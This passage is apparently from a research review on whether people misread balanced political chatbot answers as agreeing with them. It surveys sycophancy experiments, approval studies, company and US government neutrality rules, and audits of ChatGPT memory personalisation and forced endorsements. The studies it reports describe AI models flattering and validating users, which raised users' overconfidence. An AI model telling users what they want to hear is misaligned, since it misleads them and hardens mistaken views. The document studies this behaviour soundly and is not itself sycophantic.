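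A minority of people seem to have misread the answers. One in ten comments praised a balanced answer for agreeing with the user, and 9% praised it for taking a clear position, although GPT-5.4 was instructed not to take one. Among people who liked one-sided answers, 14% made the opposite mistake and praised them as even-handed. Some of these may be labelling errors, since the model that labelled the comments was given only the comment, not the answer. The agreement category is also broad enough to include people who were just glad to see their values respected.

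Hostile readings were rarer. Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low (an average of 0.25 or less), compared with 14% for one-sided answers. Of the people who gave balanced answers those low ratings, 45% complained that the answer was one-sided, and 22% that it advocated a position. Others understood the answer but objected to the two-sided format. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period," and denied that the question had two sides.

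Comments about agreement amount to about 4% of all ratings of balanced answers, and complaints of one-sidedness to about 2%. Neither figure estimates how many people misread the stance. Over half of the ratings fell between the two cut-offs, so this analysis excluded their comments. More importantly, a person who believed the answer agreed with her could easily have written only that it was clear and polite.

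People approved less of balanced answers than of answers that took their side, which also suggests that many noticed the difference. Someone who thought a balanced answer agreed with her should approve of it about as much as one that really did. On abortion, the conservative side clearly approved less of the balanced answer. But the average drop in approval was small, so people may still often read their own views into balanced answers on other issues.

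Courtesy probably contributed to the results but can't fully explain them. People praised the tone of all three types of answer, yet answers arguing the opposing side averaged below 0.5. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.4 was told to write the one-sided answers in a declarative tone and to state their arguments as facts. An opponent may have found that ruder than the balanced version of the same argument.

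### Is approval the right goal?

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose approval, knowing that it is not the same as neutrality in the ordinary sense. They argue that a neutral party is useful in mediation because both sides trust it. In their data, approval of an answer correlated with trust in the model and willingness to use it again.

They also argue that an AI that never influences anyone's political views would be a bad alternative, because it would have to withhold the facts most likely to change a person's mind. If an AI is going to influence people, it should do so fairly, but no accepted test separates fair persuasion from manipulation, so they leave the judgment to people on both sides. Each side should object to weak versions of its own arguments and to misleading arguments from its opponents, so an answer with high approval from both should contain the strongest honest case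 for each. Requiring equal approval adds a fairness condition in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society.

One objection is that many people can approve of a false statement. Another is that treating two sides equally may favour whichever is already stronger. The researchers reply that almost every live political dispute involves values as well as facts, and that people will mark down answers they find misleading. They also point out that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. They say that whether equal approval pushes models towards accurate answers is a question for future research.

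Another problem is that readers may project their own views onto an answer. For example, an answer might say, "Residents deserve to be safe, and public money should go where it does the most good. Any change to the police budget has to put the community first." The supporter may read this as a case for social workers, and the opponent as a warning against cuts. If each side felt endorsed and rated it 0.74, the gap would be zero and it would beat the answer with both cases in the invented table, which scored 0.68 and 0.66. Selecting answers for maximum equal approval would then favor those that are easiest to misread.

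Stray and colleagues rely on disapproval, which might not reveal when both sides read a balanced answer as agreeing with them. People can object to a misleading argument, but such an answer contains no argument. Each side supplies its own and has no reason to complain. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall made a related point about chatbots' "like" buttons, telling Fox Business that a like or dislike doesn't show whether the person was reacting to slant. It also doesn't show what position the person thought the answer took.

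The comments give some reason to doubt that an answer made of platitudes would score so well. Among the people who gave balanced answers very low ratings, 45% complained of oversimplification and 18% of generic or canned text, and platitudes would invite both complaints. In experiments by Tomz and Van Houweling, however, voters did not punish vague candidates. Nobody appears to have tested whether vague or specific chatbot answers get more approval from both sides.

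The balanced answers in the PARETO dataset are unlikely to have won approval by being vague, because the researchers required a separate paragraph for each side. But the researchers also suggest using simulated survey respondents to score new answers automatically, and designing answers that earn even more approval. A developer who trained a model on those scores without requiring the same format could reward vagueness while approval ratings kept rising.

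## Experiments on flattery, perceived neutrality and persuasion

People may say a chatbot was unbiased because it agreed with them, but researchers often take this answer to mean that they found it neutral. Experiments on flattery can test whether agreement has this effect, because the researchers decide beforehand whether the chatbot will take each person's side. These experiments mostly measure perceived slant, approval and attitude change, so they provide less evidence about perceived stance.

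### Chatbots that validate people and chatbots that challenge them

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The researchers divided them into four groups.

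| Conversation | What the chatbot did | Effect on extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Validating | Affirmed the person's view of gun control | Up 2.68 percentage points |
| Challenging | Questioned that view and raised other perspectives | Down 2.28 percentage points |
| Unprompted | Discussed gun control with no special instructions | No significant increase |
| Control | Talked about owning dogs and cats | (comparison group) |

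Extremity is how far a person's opinion lies from the middle of the scale. The figures come from Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), which reports that the validating chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. A third experiment, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

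People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Yet the researchers had told both kinds to be one-sided, so an impartial judge would have had reason to call both biased. So when people call a chatbot unbiased, they seem to mean, in part, that it agrees with them.

But people who say this may have understood the chatbot correctly. Someone who believes that the evidence favours gun control may think that a chatbot supplying mostly evidence for it is accurate. She knows which side it took but doesn't count that as bias. She is also more likely to wonder about a chatbot's instructions when it objects to whatever she writes than when it agrees with her.

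In other conditions, people can notice a slant in their own favour, as Democrats did when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had them compare pairs of answers and look for bias. Rathje and colleagues' participants discussed their own opinions with a single chatbot, which is much closer to how people normally use one.

This makes a bias rating as ambiguous as a fairness rating, because a reader who calls a balanced answer unbiased may think it agreed with her.

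The unprompted chatbot is the closest of the four to an ordinary balanced answer, although GPT-4o may well have leaned one way or conceded points during the conversation. The researchers expected it to make people more extreme, but it did not do so significantly. This is some evidence that people did not generally respond to ordinary answers as validation.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts by having some chatbots validate or challenge people with facts and others do so without facts. When the chatbots gave facts, people became more extreme after validation than after a challenge, but without facts there was no such difference. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but one-sided facts accounted for the effects on extremity and certainty.

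Someone who misreads a balanced answer as agreement may feel validated, but the answer still gives her facts from both sides, so this experiment suggests that her view should not harden much. It might harden more if she took in only the half that suited her, and the death penalty experiment suggests that she would at least find that half more convincing.

### "Objective" advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar confusion in advice about personal conflicts. They first showed that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third,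 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

Participants whose behaviour the AI affirmed rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" than those it criticised, depending on the experiment. They were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and rated its replies higher in quality.

Many participants described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only echoed what they said. These descriptions were in participants' own words and were not answers to a question about slant, but they fit Rathje and colleagues' result. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, with 801 people, affirmation had a larger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. The experiment measured that impression but did not vary it, so some people may have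 called the reply objective because it affirmed them.

An impersonal answer that sides with the user can apparently influence them as much as a friendly one. In another of the experiments, participants who read warm, human-sounding replies and those who read impersonal ones did not differ significantly in how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often interpreted "neutral" responses as implicitly affirming. This is one of the few direct reports of people perceiving agreement in AI text that was not meant to express any.

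Cheng and colleagues' remark may not apply to politics. Someone who asks "was I wrong to skip my sister's wedding?" expects the adviser to say so if she was, so she can reasonably take a lack of criticism as approval. Someone who asks whether a city should move money from the police to social services has done nothing that the chatbot might condemn. The situations become more alike if he states his own opinion first, because he may then take the absence of an objection as agreement. The remark also concerns only one party to each quarrel. To find out whether both sides feel affirmed, researchers would have to show the same neutral reply to the sister.

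### When agreement looks insincere

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested a balanced chatbot by having 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o. They chose the topic because opinion on it was almost evenly divided in an earlier test. One version gave both pros and cons throughout, whatever the user said. Another adopted the user's position and argued for it. Half the chatbots of each kind praised the user, and the rest kept a neutral, professional tone.

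Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Gave pros and cons | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Without praise | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement seemed insincere when it came with praise, but without praise it seemed more sincere than balance did. People also tended to trust chatbots they thought were authentic. The differences are less than half a point and the evidence for the pattern is modest (p = 0.033), but they suggest that users are least likely to suspect a chatbot that agrees with them without praising them. Participants rated whether the chatbot seemed artificial or eager to please, not whether it seemed slanted.

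The balanced chatbots also provoked more reactance, the defensive irritation people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Reactance averaged 2.75 for the balanced chatbots and 2.09 for the agreeing ones, so most people were not very annoyed by either. But some people apparently resisted a chatbot that did no more than keep mentioning the other side. This result is closer to low approval than to a hostile reading, because Sun and Wang did not ask which side the chatbot favoured.

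A less prominent result bears more directly on projection. To check that people noticed the difference between the two versions, Sun and Wang asked them to rate statements such as "The LLM agent appeared to adjust its opinions to match mine". The agreeing chatbots averaged 4.58 out of 7 and the balanced ones 4.01, almost exactly the midpoint. So people who had talked to a chatbot told to stay balanced did not, on average, reject the idea that it had adjusted its opinions to match theirs.

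Some users who reported that a balanced chatbot agreed with them may have been projecting their own views onto its answers. But half of the balanced chatbots had instructions for praise that included the phrase "You're absolutely right!" A user who read that before a list of pros and cons would have had good reason to report some agreement. Separate averages for the balanced chatbots that gave no praise would help show whether users were projecting.

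Attitudes towards self-driving cars did not change significantly overall, and most individuals shifted only slightly or not at all.

### A warning about ChatGPT's politics

In these experiments, what the chatbot wrote affected how biased or sincere people thought it was. People who already expect bias may also respond differently to the same chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that mainstream economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

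1. The participant rated how strongly she held the belief, from 0 to 4.
2. She saw either a blank screen or one of three messages about bias in AI.
3. She discussed the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. In every group, ChatGPT's instructions were to persuade her of the economists' view without making up evidence.
4. She rated the belief again.

One message cautioned generally that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. Another warned that ChatGPT's training data might make it favour the party the participant opposed. The strongest message repeated this warning and added true information about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inauguration and saw him with Trump.

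| Message before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | (comparison group) |
| Warning of bias against the person's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general caution had no detectable effect. Of the people who received no message, 34.4% gave up their mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who received the strongest warning.

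The transcripts suggest that people responded to the warning by engaging more with ChatGPT rather than ignoring it. After the strongest warning, they wrote and argued more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that they dismissed ChatGPT's arguments without considering them. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning, because people put effort into defending their side against a supposed opponent.

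The warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether the belief fitted the person's party. This is hard to explain as sensible distrust of a source that is biased against you. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control. People don't expect that argument from a left-leaning source, so it should carry extra weight. People seem to have resisted a source that they associated with the other side, whatever it was arguing, although some may not have known which party usually supports rent control.

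The results resemble those of the experiments in which the same article seemed more or less hostile depending on which newspaper had supposedly published it. However, although ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, its replies were not fixed. People who argued more would have received different replies, which may have been less persuasive.

The experiment measured attitude change. DiGiuseppe and Robison also measured perceived slant by asking whether ChatGPT had a political bias, and the warnings made more people say it was biased against their party. They did not ask which position ChatGPT had taken in the conversation, which was probably clear to most people because it was openly trying to persuade them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a warning would lead someone to misread a balanced answer. It does suggest that if the opponent of the police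 proposal had just heard that the chatbot's maker supported his rivals, he would probably pick out the supporters' paragraph and argue with it.

The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. Most people who saw no message had no strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. If politicians persuade more of them that it belongs to one side, the same answers may meet more resistance.

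### Text that looks neutral can still move people

Balanced answers can change people's views without being misread. Fisher and colleagues tested how their liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots influenced people in two tasks. In one, people acted as a city's mayor and divided spare money among public safety, schools, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision.

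Democrats who consulted the chatbot with a conservative bias cut the schools' share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the one with a liberal bias gave schools 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. The two chatbots used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different themes, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. Only 54% of people who had used a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Because the researchers told nobody beforehand that the chatbot might be slanted, many people seem to have mistaken one-sided advice for impartial help.

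In the other task, people said whether they supported obscure policies before and after asking the chatbot about them. The liberal shift among users of the neutral version occurred in this task, on policies that liberals usually favour. One of these was the Lacey Act of 1900, which penalises illegal trafficking in wildlife and plants. Fisher and colleagues suggest that party loyalties have little effect on such issues because politicians rarely tell their supporters what to think about them. The shift may also simply reflect what people learned about the policies. About 81% of participants began by asking what the policy was, and many people who learn that a law combats wildlife trafficking will support it, however neutral the description. The experiment can't show how much of the shift the neutral chatbot caused, because every participant used some version of the chatbot.

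In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which was given either no political instructions or instructions to write from a liberal or conservative perspective. Everyone then gave opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

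| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative perspective | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal perspective | 3.67 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, by 0.14 standard deviations. Shu and colleagues attribute this to a slant in how the model presents true facts. They measured attitude change but did not ask readers whether they noticed a slant. The result is also relative to Wikipedia, and nobody showed that its summaries were perfectly neutral.

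If people projected their own politics onto the ordinary summaries, liberals should have become more liberal and conservatives more conservative, rather than there being a small shift in one direction. Shu and colleagues found no significant difference between those summaries and Wikipedia's among liberals, moderates or conservatives. But this is weak evidence against projection, because people could have read their own views into Wikipedia's text just as easily. Comparison with a group that read nothing would have shown whether both texts pushed the two sides apart.

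The summaries deliberately slanted in a liberal direction moved all three groups, including conservatives, about 0.2 points in that direction. Those slanted in a conservative direction had a significant effect only on conservatives. Slanted text can therefore reinforce the views of people who already agree with it, but it can also persuade people on the other side.

### Whether a misread balanced answer would harden views

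*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person who reasons by Bayes' rule but hears mostly confirmation from a chatbot. She becomes more certain of a mistaken idea without getting closer to the truth. The same could plausibly happen if she mistakes balanced answers for confirmation.

Suppose the supporter of the police proposal is 70% sure she is right and thinks a chatbot's verdict on such a question would be correct 80% of the time. If she reads a balanced answer as siding with her, her odds of being right go from 7:3 to 28:3, so she becomes about 90% sure. The opponent is 70% sure the proposal is wrong, misreads the same answer in his own favour and also ends up about 90% sure. If they had understood that the answer gave no verdict, neither would have had this reason to become more confident.

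Several results make parts of this account plausible. Kim and colleagues found that many people missed even explicit disagreement, and Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as affirmation. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people's beliefs tended to move towards the position they thought the AI held. Rathje and colleagues showed that people became more extreme and more certain when the AI actually validated their views, at least when it also gave them one-sided facts.

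That last condition is also the main reason for doubt. A chatbot that validates someone gives her new material for her side and leaves out the rest, whereas a balanced answer also gives her the best arguments against it. The unprompted chatbot had no significant effect, which adds to the doubt but can't rule out harm to a minority. If one reader in ten mistook an ordinary answer for agreement and became 2.68 points more extreme, the average would rise by only 0.27 points. The first experiment's groups of about 270 people were too small to detect that.

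It is even less clear whether people who mistake a balanced answer for opposition would hold their views more firmly or moderate them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. The conversations suggest that some people with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This finding is exploratory, and it conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' experiments, in which chatbots that challenged people's views made those views less extreme.

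None of these experiments recorded which side people thought a balanced answer had taken and then checked whether those who saw agreement in it became more certain. Even that comparison would leave some doubt about whether misreading the answer made them more certain. Chatbots may sometimes tailor their answers to the user, which *AI Pandering* tests in ChatGPT and Grok, and then the agreement would be real. Researchers also can't randomly assign people to misread a text. People who are already becoming more certain may be the most likely to find agreement in it, so their growing certainty could be causing the misreading.

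## What deployed chatbots are told to say, and whether each side gets the same answer

The supporter and the opponent of the police proposal might each report that a chatbot agreed with them. If they read the same text, at least one of them misread it. But they may have read different texts because the chatbot remembered something about each of them, they worded their requests differently, or they used different chatbots. Company rules describe what a chatbot should write, while researchers who audit chatbots collect and score real answers. These audits measure the text itself, not perceived stance, perceived slant, approval or attitude change.

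### Company rules on political opinions

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their chatbots to give roughly balanced answers by default. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Under the new prompt, Claude should not volunteer political opinions or use persuasive rhetoric, and it should choose neutral terms. It should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that people who hold it would think the author shared it. Anthropic had also trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior and not to push users to "challenge their perspectives".

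Two of these rules could make a balanced answer easier to misread. A supporter of the police proposal who sees her argument put in the words she would use herself has more reason to feel that the author shares it. And if the answer never challenges her, she sees no sign of disagreement. She may then take the answer as agreement, since Cheng and colleagues reported in research on personal quarrels that people often take neutral replies as affirmation. Both effects are plausible, but they are guesses.

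OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), ChatGPT should be objective by default, "with the user in control". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, which a user can override. Under another rule on the list, the model should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. So if the supporter asks for the best case for her proposal and the opponent asks for the best case against it, ChatGPT should help both.

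Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can add instructions too. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command from OpenAI through these developers to users. The company argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So the same model can follow different political instructions in different apps.

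In late 2023, Google announced a "responsible and cautious approach" to election topics, as quoted in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). Elon Musk, who owns Grok's maker, xAI, has by contrast said he wants the model to be more in line with his own political views, according to Moa Johansson, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology, in the university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

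### What the US government asks of the models it buys

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers the large language models that federal agencies buy, so it does not regulate what ChatGPT tells a voter at home. Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, explained how agencies should apply it that December. As Vought (2025) sets out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the order has two principles:

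- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to give a verdict on factual questions that good evidence has settled. The neutrality principle has an exception much like OpenAI's, which lets a model argue for one side when the user asks it to. The neutrality principle covers only slant that developers introduce on purpose, so a model that had drifted into telling each user what they wanted to hear would arguably comply.

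Vought requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. He gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own procurement letter in May. Every seller must supply an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests and for the instructions that govern answers on matters "subject to individual interpretation". If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and agencies need not apply it to national security systems.

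Only the reporting channel involves readers, and complaints reveal hostile readings much better than projection.

### The same questions with memory on and off

The Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project provides the most direct evidence on whether ChatGPT gives each side a different answer. The researchers tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. Many other audits send questions through a developer interface, which bypasses the instructions, tools and memory of the product that people use.

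Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party and how they planned to vote, and the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent ChatGPT questions about candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. In one question, it gave the cost of living as the user's main concern and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race.

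The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had drawn on memory.

The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Some of the difference between an answer with memory and one without is due to chance, so the researchers subtracted the usual difference between two answers without memory. Personalisation added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points.

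That shift is very small. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican ask the same question, memory moves each answer by the average amount, and the ratings follow a bell curve. The Republican would get the more Republican-leaning answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if memory made no difference.

But a small average could also hide a few large changes. If memory moved one answer in 36 by three full points and left the others alone, the average shift would be the same. The project published two examples of voting advice that changed a good deal:

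| User | Main concern | Slant with memory off | Slant with memory on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican in Ohio | Prescription drug costs | −1.5 | 0 |
| Democrat in Michigan | Protecting democracy | 0 | −3, with a recommendation to vote for the Democrat |

The Michigan user would be right to say that ChatGPT agreed with her. ChatGPT also personalised the Ohio user's answer in his party's favour, but this only moved it from a Democratic slant to none, so he would be wrong to say that it agreed with him. Evidence that answers move towards the user's side therefore does not show that they end up on that side.

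The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The other differences were mostly in emphasis and were largest for questions about the news. Answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to an excerpt that Nieman Lab published from the Algorithms+Elections Project.

The audit may underestimate personalisation. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name, rough location and patterns of use. Political scientists also chose the questions, and people writing their own might reveal more about their views. But the results are preliminary, and participants could hide parts of an answer before sharing it. None of the example questions asked ChatGPT to judge a policy, such as moving money from the police to social services, so the shift could be larger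 or smaller for questions of that kind.

Researchers at MIT are also studying how chatbots' election answers vary by user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they think it is too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias. But one of them, Adam Berinsky, says voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

### Asking for one side and getting it

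People can get different answers from the same chatbot even if it has no memory of them. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They combined each of 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. They asked for each text in three versions, one neutral, one arguing for the proposal and one arguing against it, which made 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in total.

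All six models usually took the position stated in the request. When the request called the proposal a good idea, between 83% and 93% of texts supported it, depending on the model. When the request called it a bad idea, at least 97% opposed it. The figures for OpenAI's model were 83% and 98%. A supporter and an opponent who each ask for help with an opinion piece will therefore usually get a text that agrees with them. Both can accurately report that agreement, but it doesn't show that the model weighed the question and came down on their side.

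A less obvious cue in the request may have a similar effect. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already assumes an answer. This may be why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral, even though they included both cutting taxes and raising them to pay for defence. The researchers acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals could explain this result, and they warn against treating it as general political support.

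Even the type of text a user requests can affect which side a chatbot takes. When given 77 neutral requests on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 neutral ones, and refused 3 times. If two people each picked one of those requests at random, they would get texts on opposite sides about 15% of the time, even if neither had a history with Grok or stated an opinion.

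An ordinary conversation gives a model many more such cues. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" during the 2024 campaign, and that the traits they associated with candidates changed over time. The Swedish researchers sent single requests with no earlier conversation, and plan to study the effect of a user's history next. Sycophancy could add to that effect if a chatbot gives in when people argue with it over several turns.

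### Two audits that disagree about ChatGPT

The Swedish study and the Washington Post's test of six chatbots give nearly opposite impressions of OpenAI's models. The middle column below shows the Post's figures for the models, as reported by The Decoder. The last column shows the number of Swedish proposals, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral.

| Company | Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: proposals with mostly neutral texts |
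|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 |
| xAI | 40% | 9 |
| Google | 7% | 43 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. Several differences between the two tests could explain this.

The Post's 30-word limit may explain why its results differ from those of the Swedish researchers, who left room for several hundred words. But Google's Gemini nearly always presented both sides under the same limit, so 30 words can be enough. OpenAI's model, unlike Google's, seems to drop the second side when space is short.

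The audits also counted different things. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded whether a text supported the proposal, whichever party it came from, while the Post recorded whether arguments leaned left or right. The Swedish "neutral" category includes descriptive or unclear texts, so an essay that only explains how the euro works would count as neutral without presenting either side. Both audits tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, but the Post used newer or larger versions of Claude and Gemini.

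The kind of request probably mattered as well. The Post asked about American policy disputes, and American raters had already seen the largest slant in OpenAI's models on such questions in 2025. The Swedish researchers asked for texts in Swedish on proposals that often have no American equivalent. They found every model closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

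OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the newspaper's results, so the 80% figure may not describe what most ChatGPT users see. But if the figure is roughly right for very short answers, a left-leaning user who asks for a quick reply and reports that ChatGPT agreed with her is often correct, though she might get a balanced answer if she asked for an essay. The Decoder adds that sorting arguments into left and right may be too simple, since some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

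### What happens when researchers forbid hedging

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on another audit, in which the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. The prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, and the two agreed on fewer than one race in ten.

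This result is compatible with the Princeton audit, in which ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone, because Convovo prohibited the balanced answer that ChatGPT would normally give. OpenAI also objected that the studio had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A model can strongly favor one side when forced to choose and still write ordinary answers that take no side. A user who knows about this tendency may wrongly suspect those answers of taking a side too.

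Convovo's result shows how much the choice of chatbot can matter. If a Republican asks Grok and a Democrat asks GPT, and both insist on a name, each will usually get the one they hoped for. Grok's sources may contribute to this. It consulted a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%.

An audit by Forum AI found a similar split in answers to more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. In the Post's test, however, even Grok's one-sided answers leaned left more often than right. Trans rights were an exception, and The Decoder notes that Grok's answers on that topic matched Musk's public position. Whether Grok agrees with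 a conservative user may therefore depend on whether the question is about candidates, taxes or trans rights.

### Scores for text do not show what readers understood

None of these audits measured which side users thought an answer took. A reporter classified the Post's answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the Swedish texts, and two other AI models judged the Princeton ones. The slant they report is therefore the reporter's or the models' judgment, and users may have seen more slant in the same text, less or none.

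The judges can also be wrong, as Liu and colleagues' test of AI models as readers suggested. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared a sample of 540 texts for two people to check, but the check is not complete. The Princeton results are less vulnerable to this problem because the judges compared answers to the same user's question. If a judge rated every answer as slightly too Democratic, the error would be the same with memory on and off, so it would cancel out.

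Ordinary users also can't make that comparison. The judges had four versions side by side, and a difference of 0.08 points would be almost impossible to notice in a single answer. The Princeton participants read each answer before sharing it, so the researchers could have asked them whether it favoured a candidate. If Democrats and Republicans had both said the answers favoured their own side as often with memory off as with it on, personalisation could not have explained this.

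For now, the effect of memory looks too small to explain why many people on both sides would say that ChatGPT agreed with them. The wording of their requests is a much more likely explanation, at least when they ask for a case for one side or reveal their own opinion. Neither can explain why some of Stray and colleagues' participants praised balanced answers for agreeing with the user, because the researchers prepared those answers in advance.

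## How to write and train answers whose position is hard to misread

Some readers think a text agrees with them even when it takes no side and is the same for everyone, so giving everyone the same answer won't by itself prevent misreading. Developers can also make the answer state its position plainly. It can do this without giving an opinion, for example by saying, "I am not taking a side, because this depends on what your city values most."

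*AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes an AI system for detecting evasive political answers, makes a similar distinction. If someone asks "Have you seen my chocolates?", "Yes, they are in the kitchen" is a clear reply. "No comment" is unhelpful but clearly a refusal. "The children were in your room this morning" is ambivalent, because it hints at a culprit and leaves the listener to infer the rest. A balanced answer that doesn't state its position has the same weakness, because readers can infer the position they prefer.

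### One question answered in four ways

Suppose the supporter of the police proposal tells a chatbot that her city should move a tenth of the police budget to crisis teams, and asks whether she is right. The four answers below and the evidence they mention are invented. **Bold** marks wording she could quote as support, *italics* mark wording an opponent could quote, and ***bold italics*** mark wording either could quote.

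The vague answer hedges throughout:

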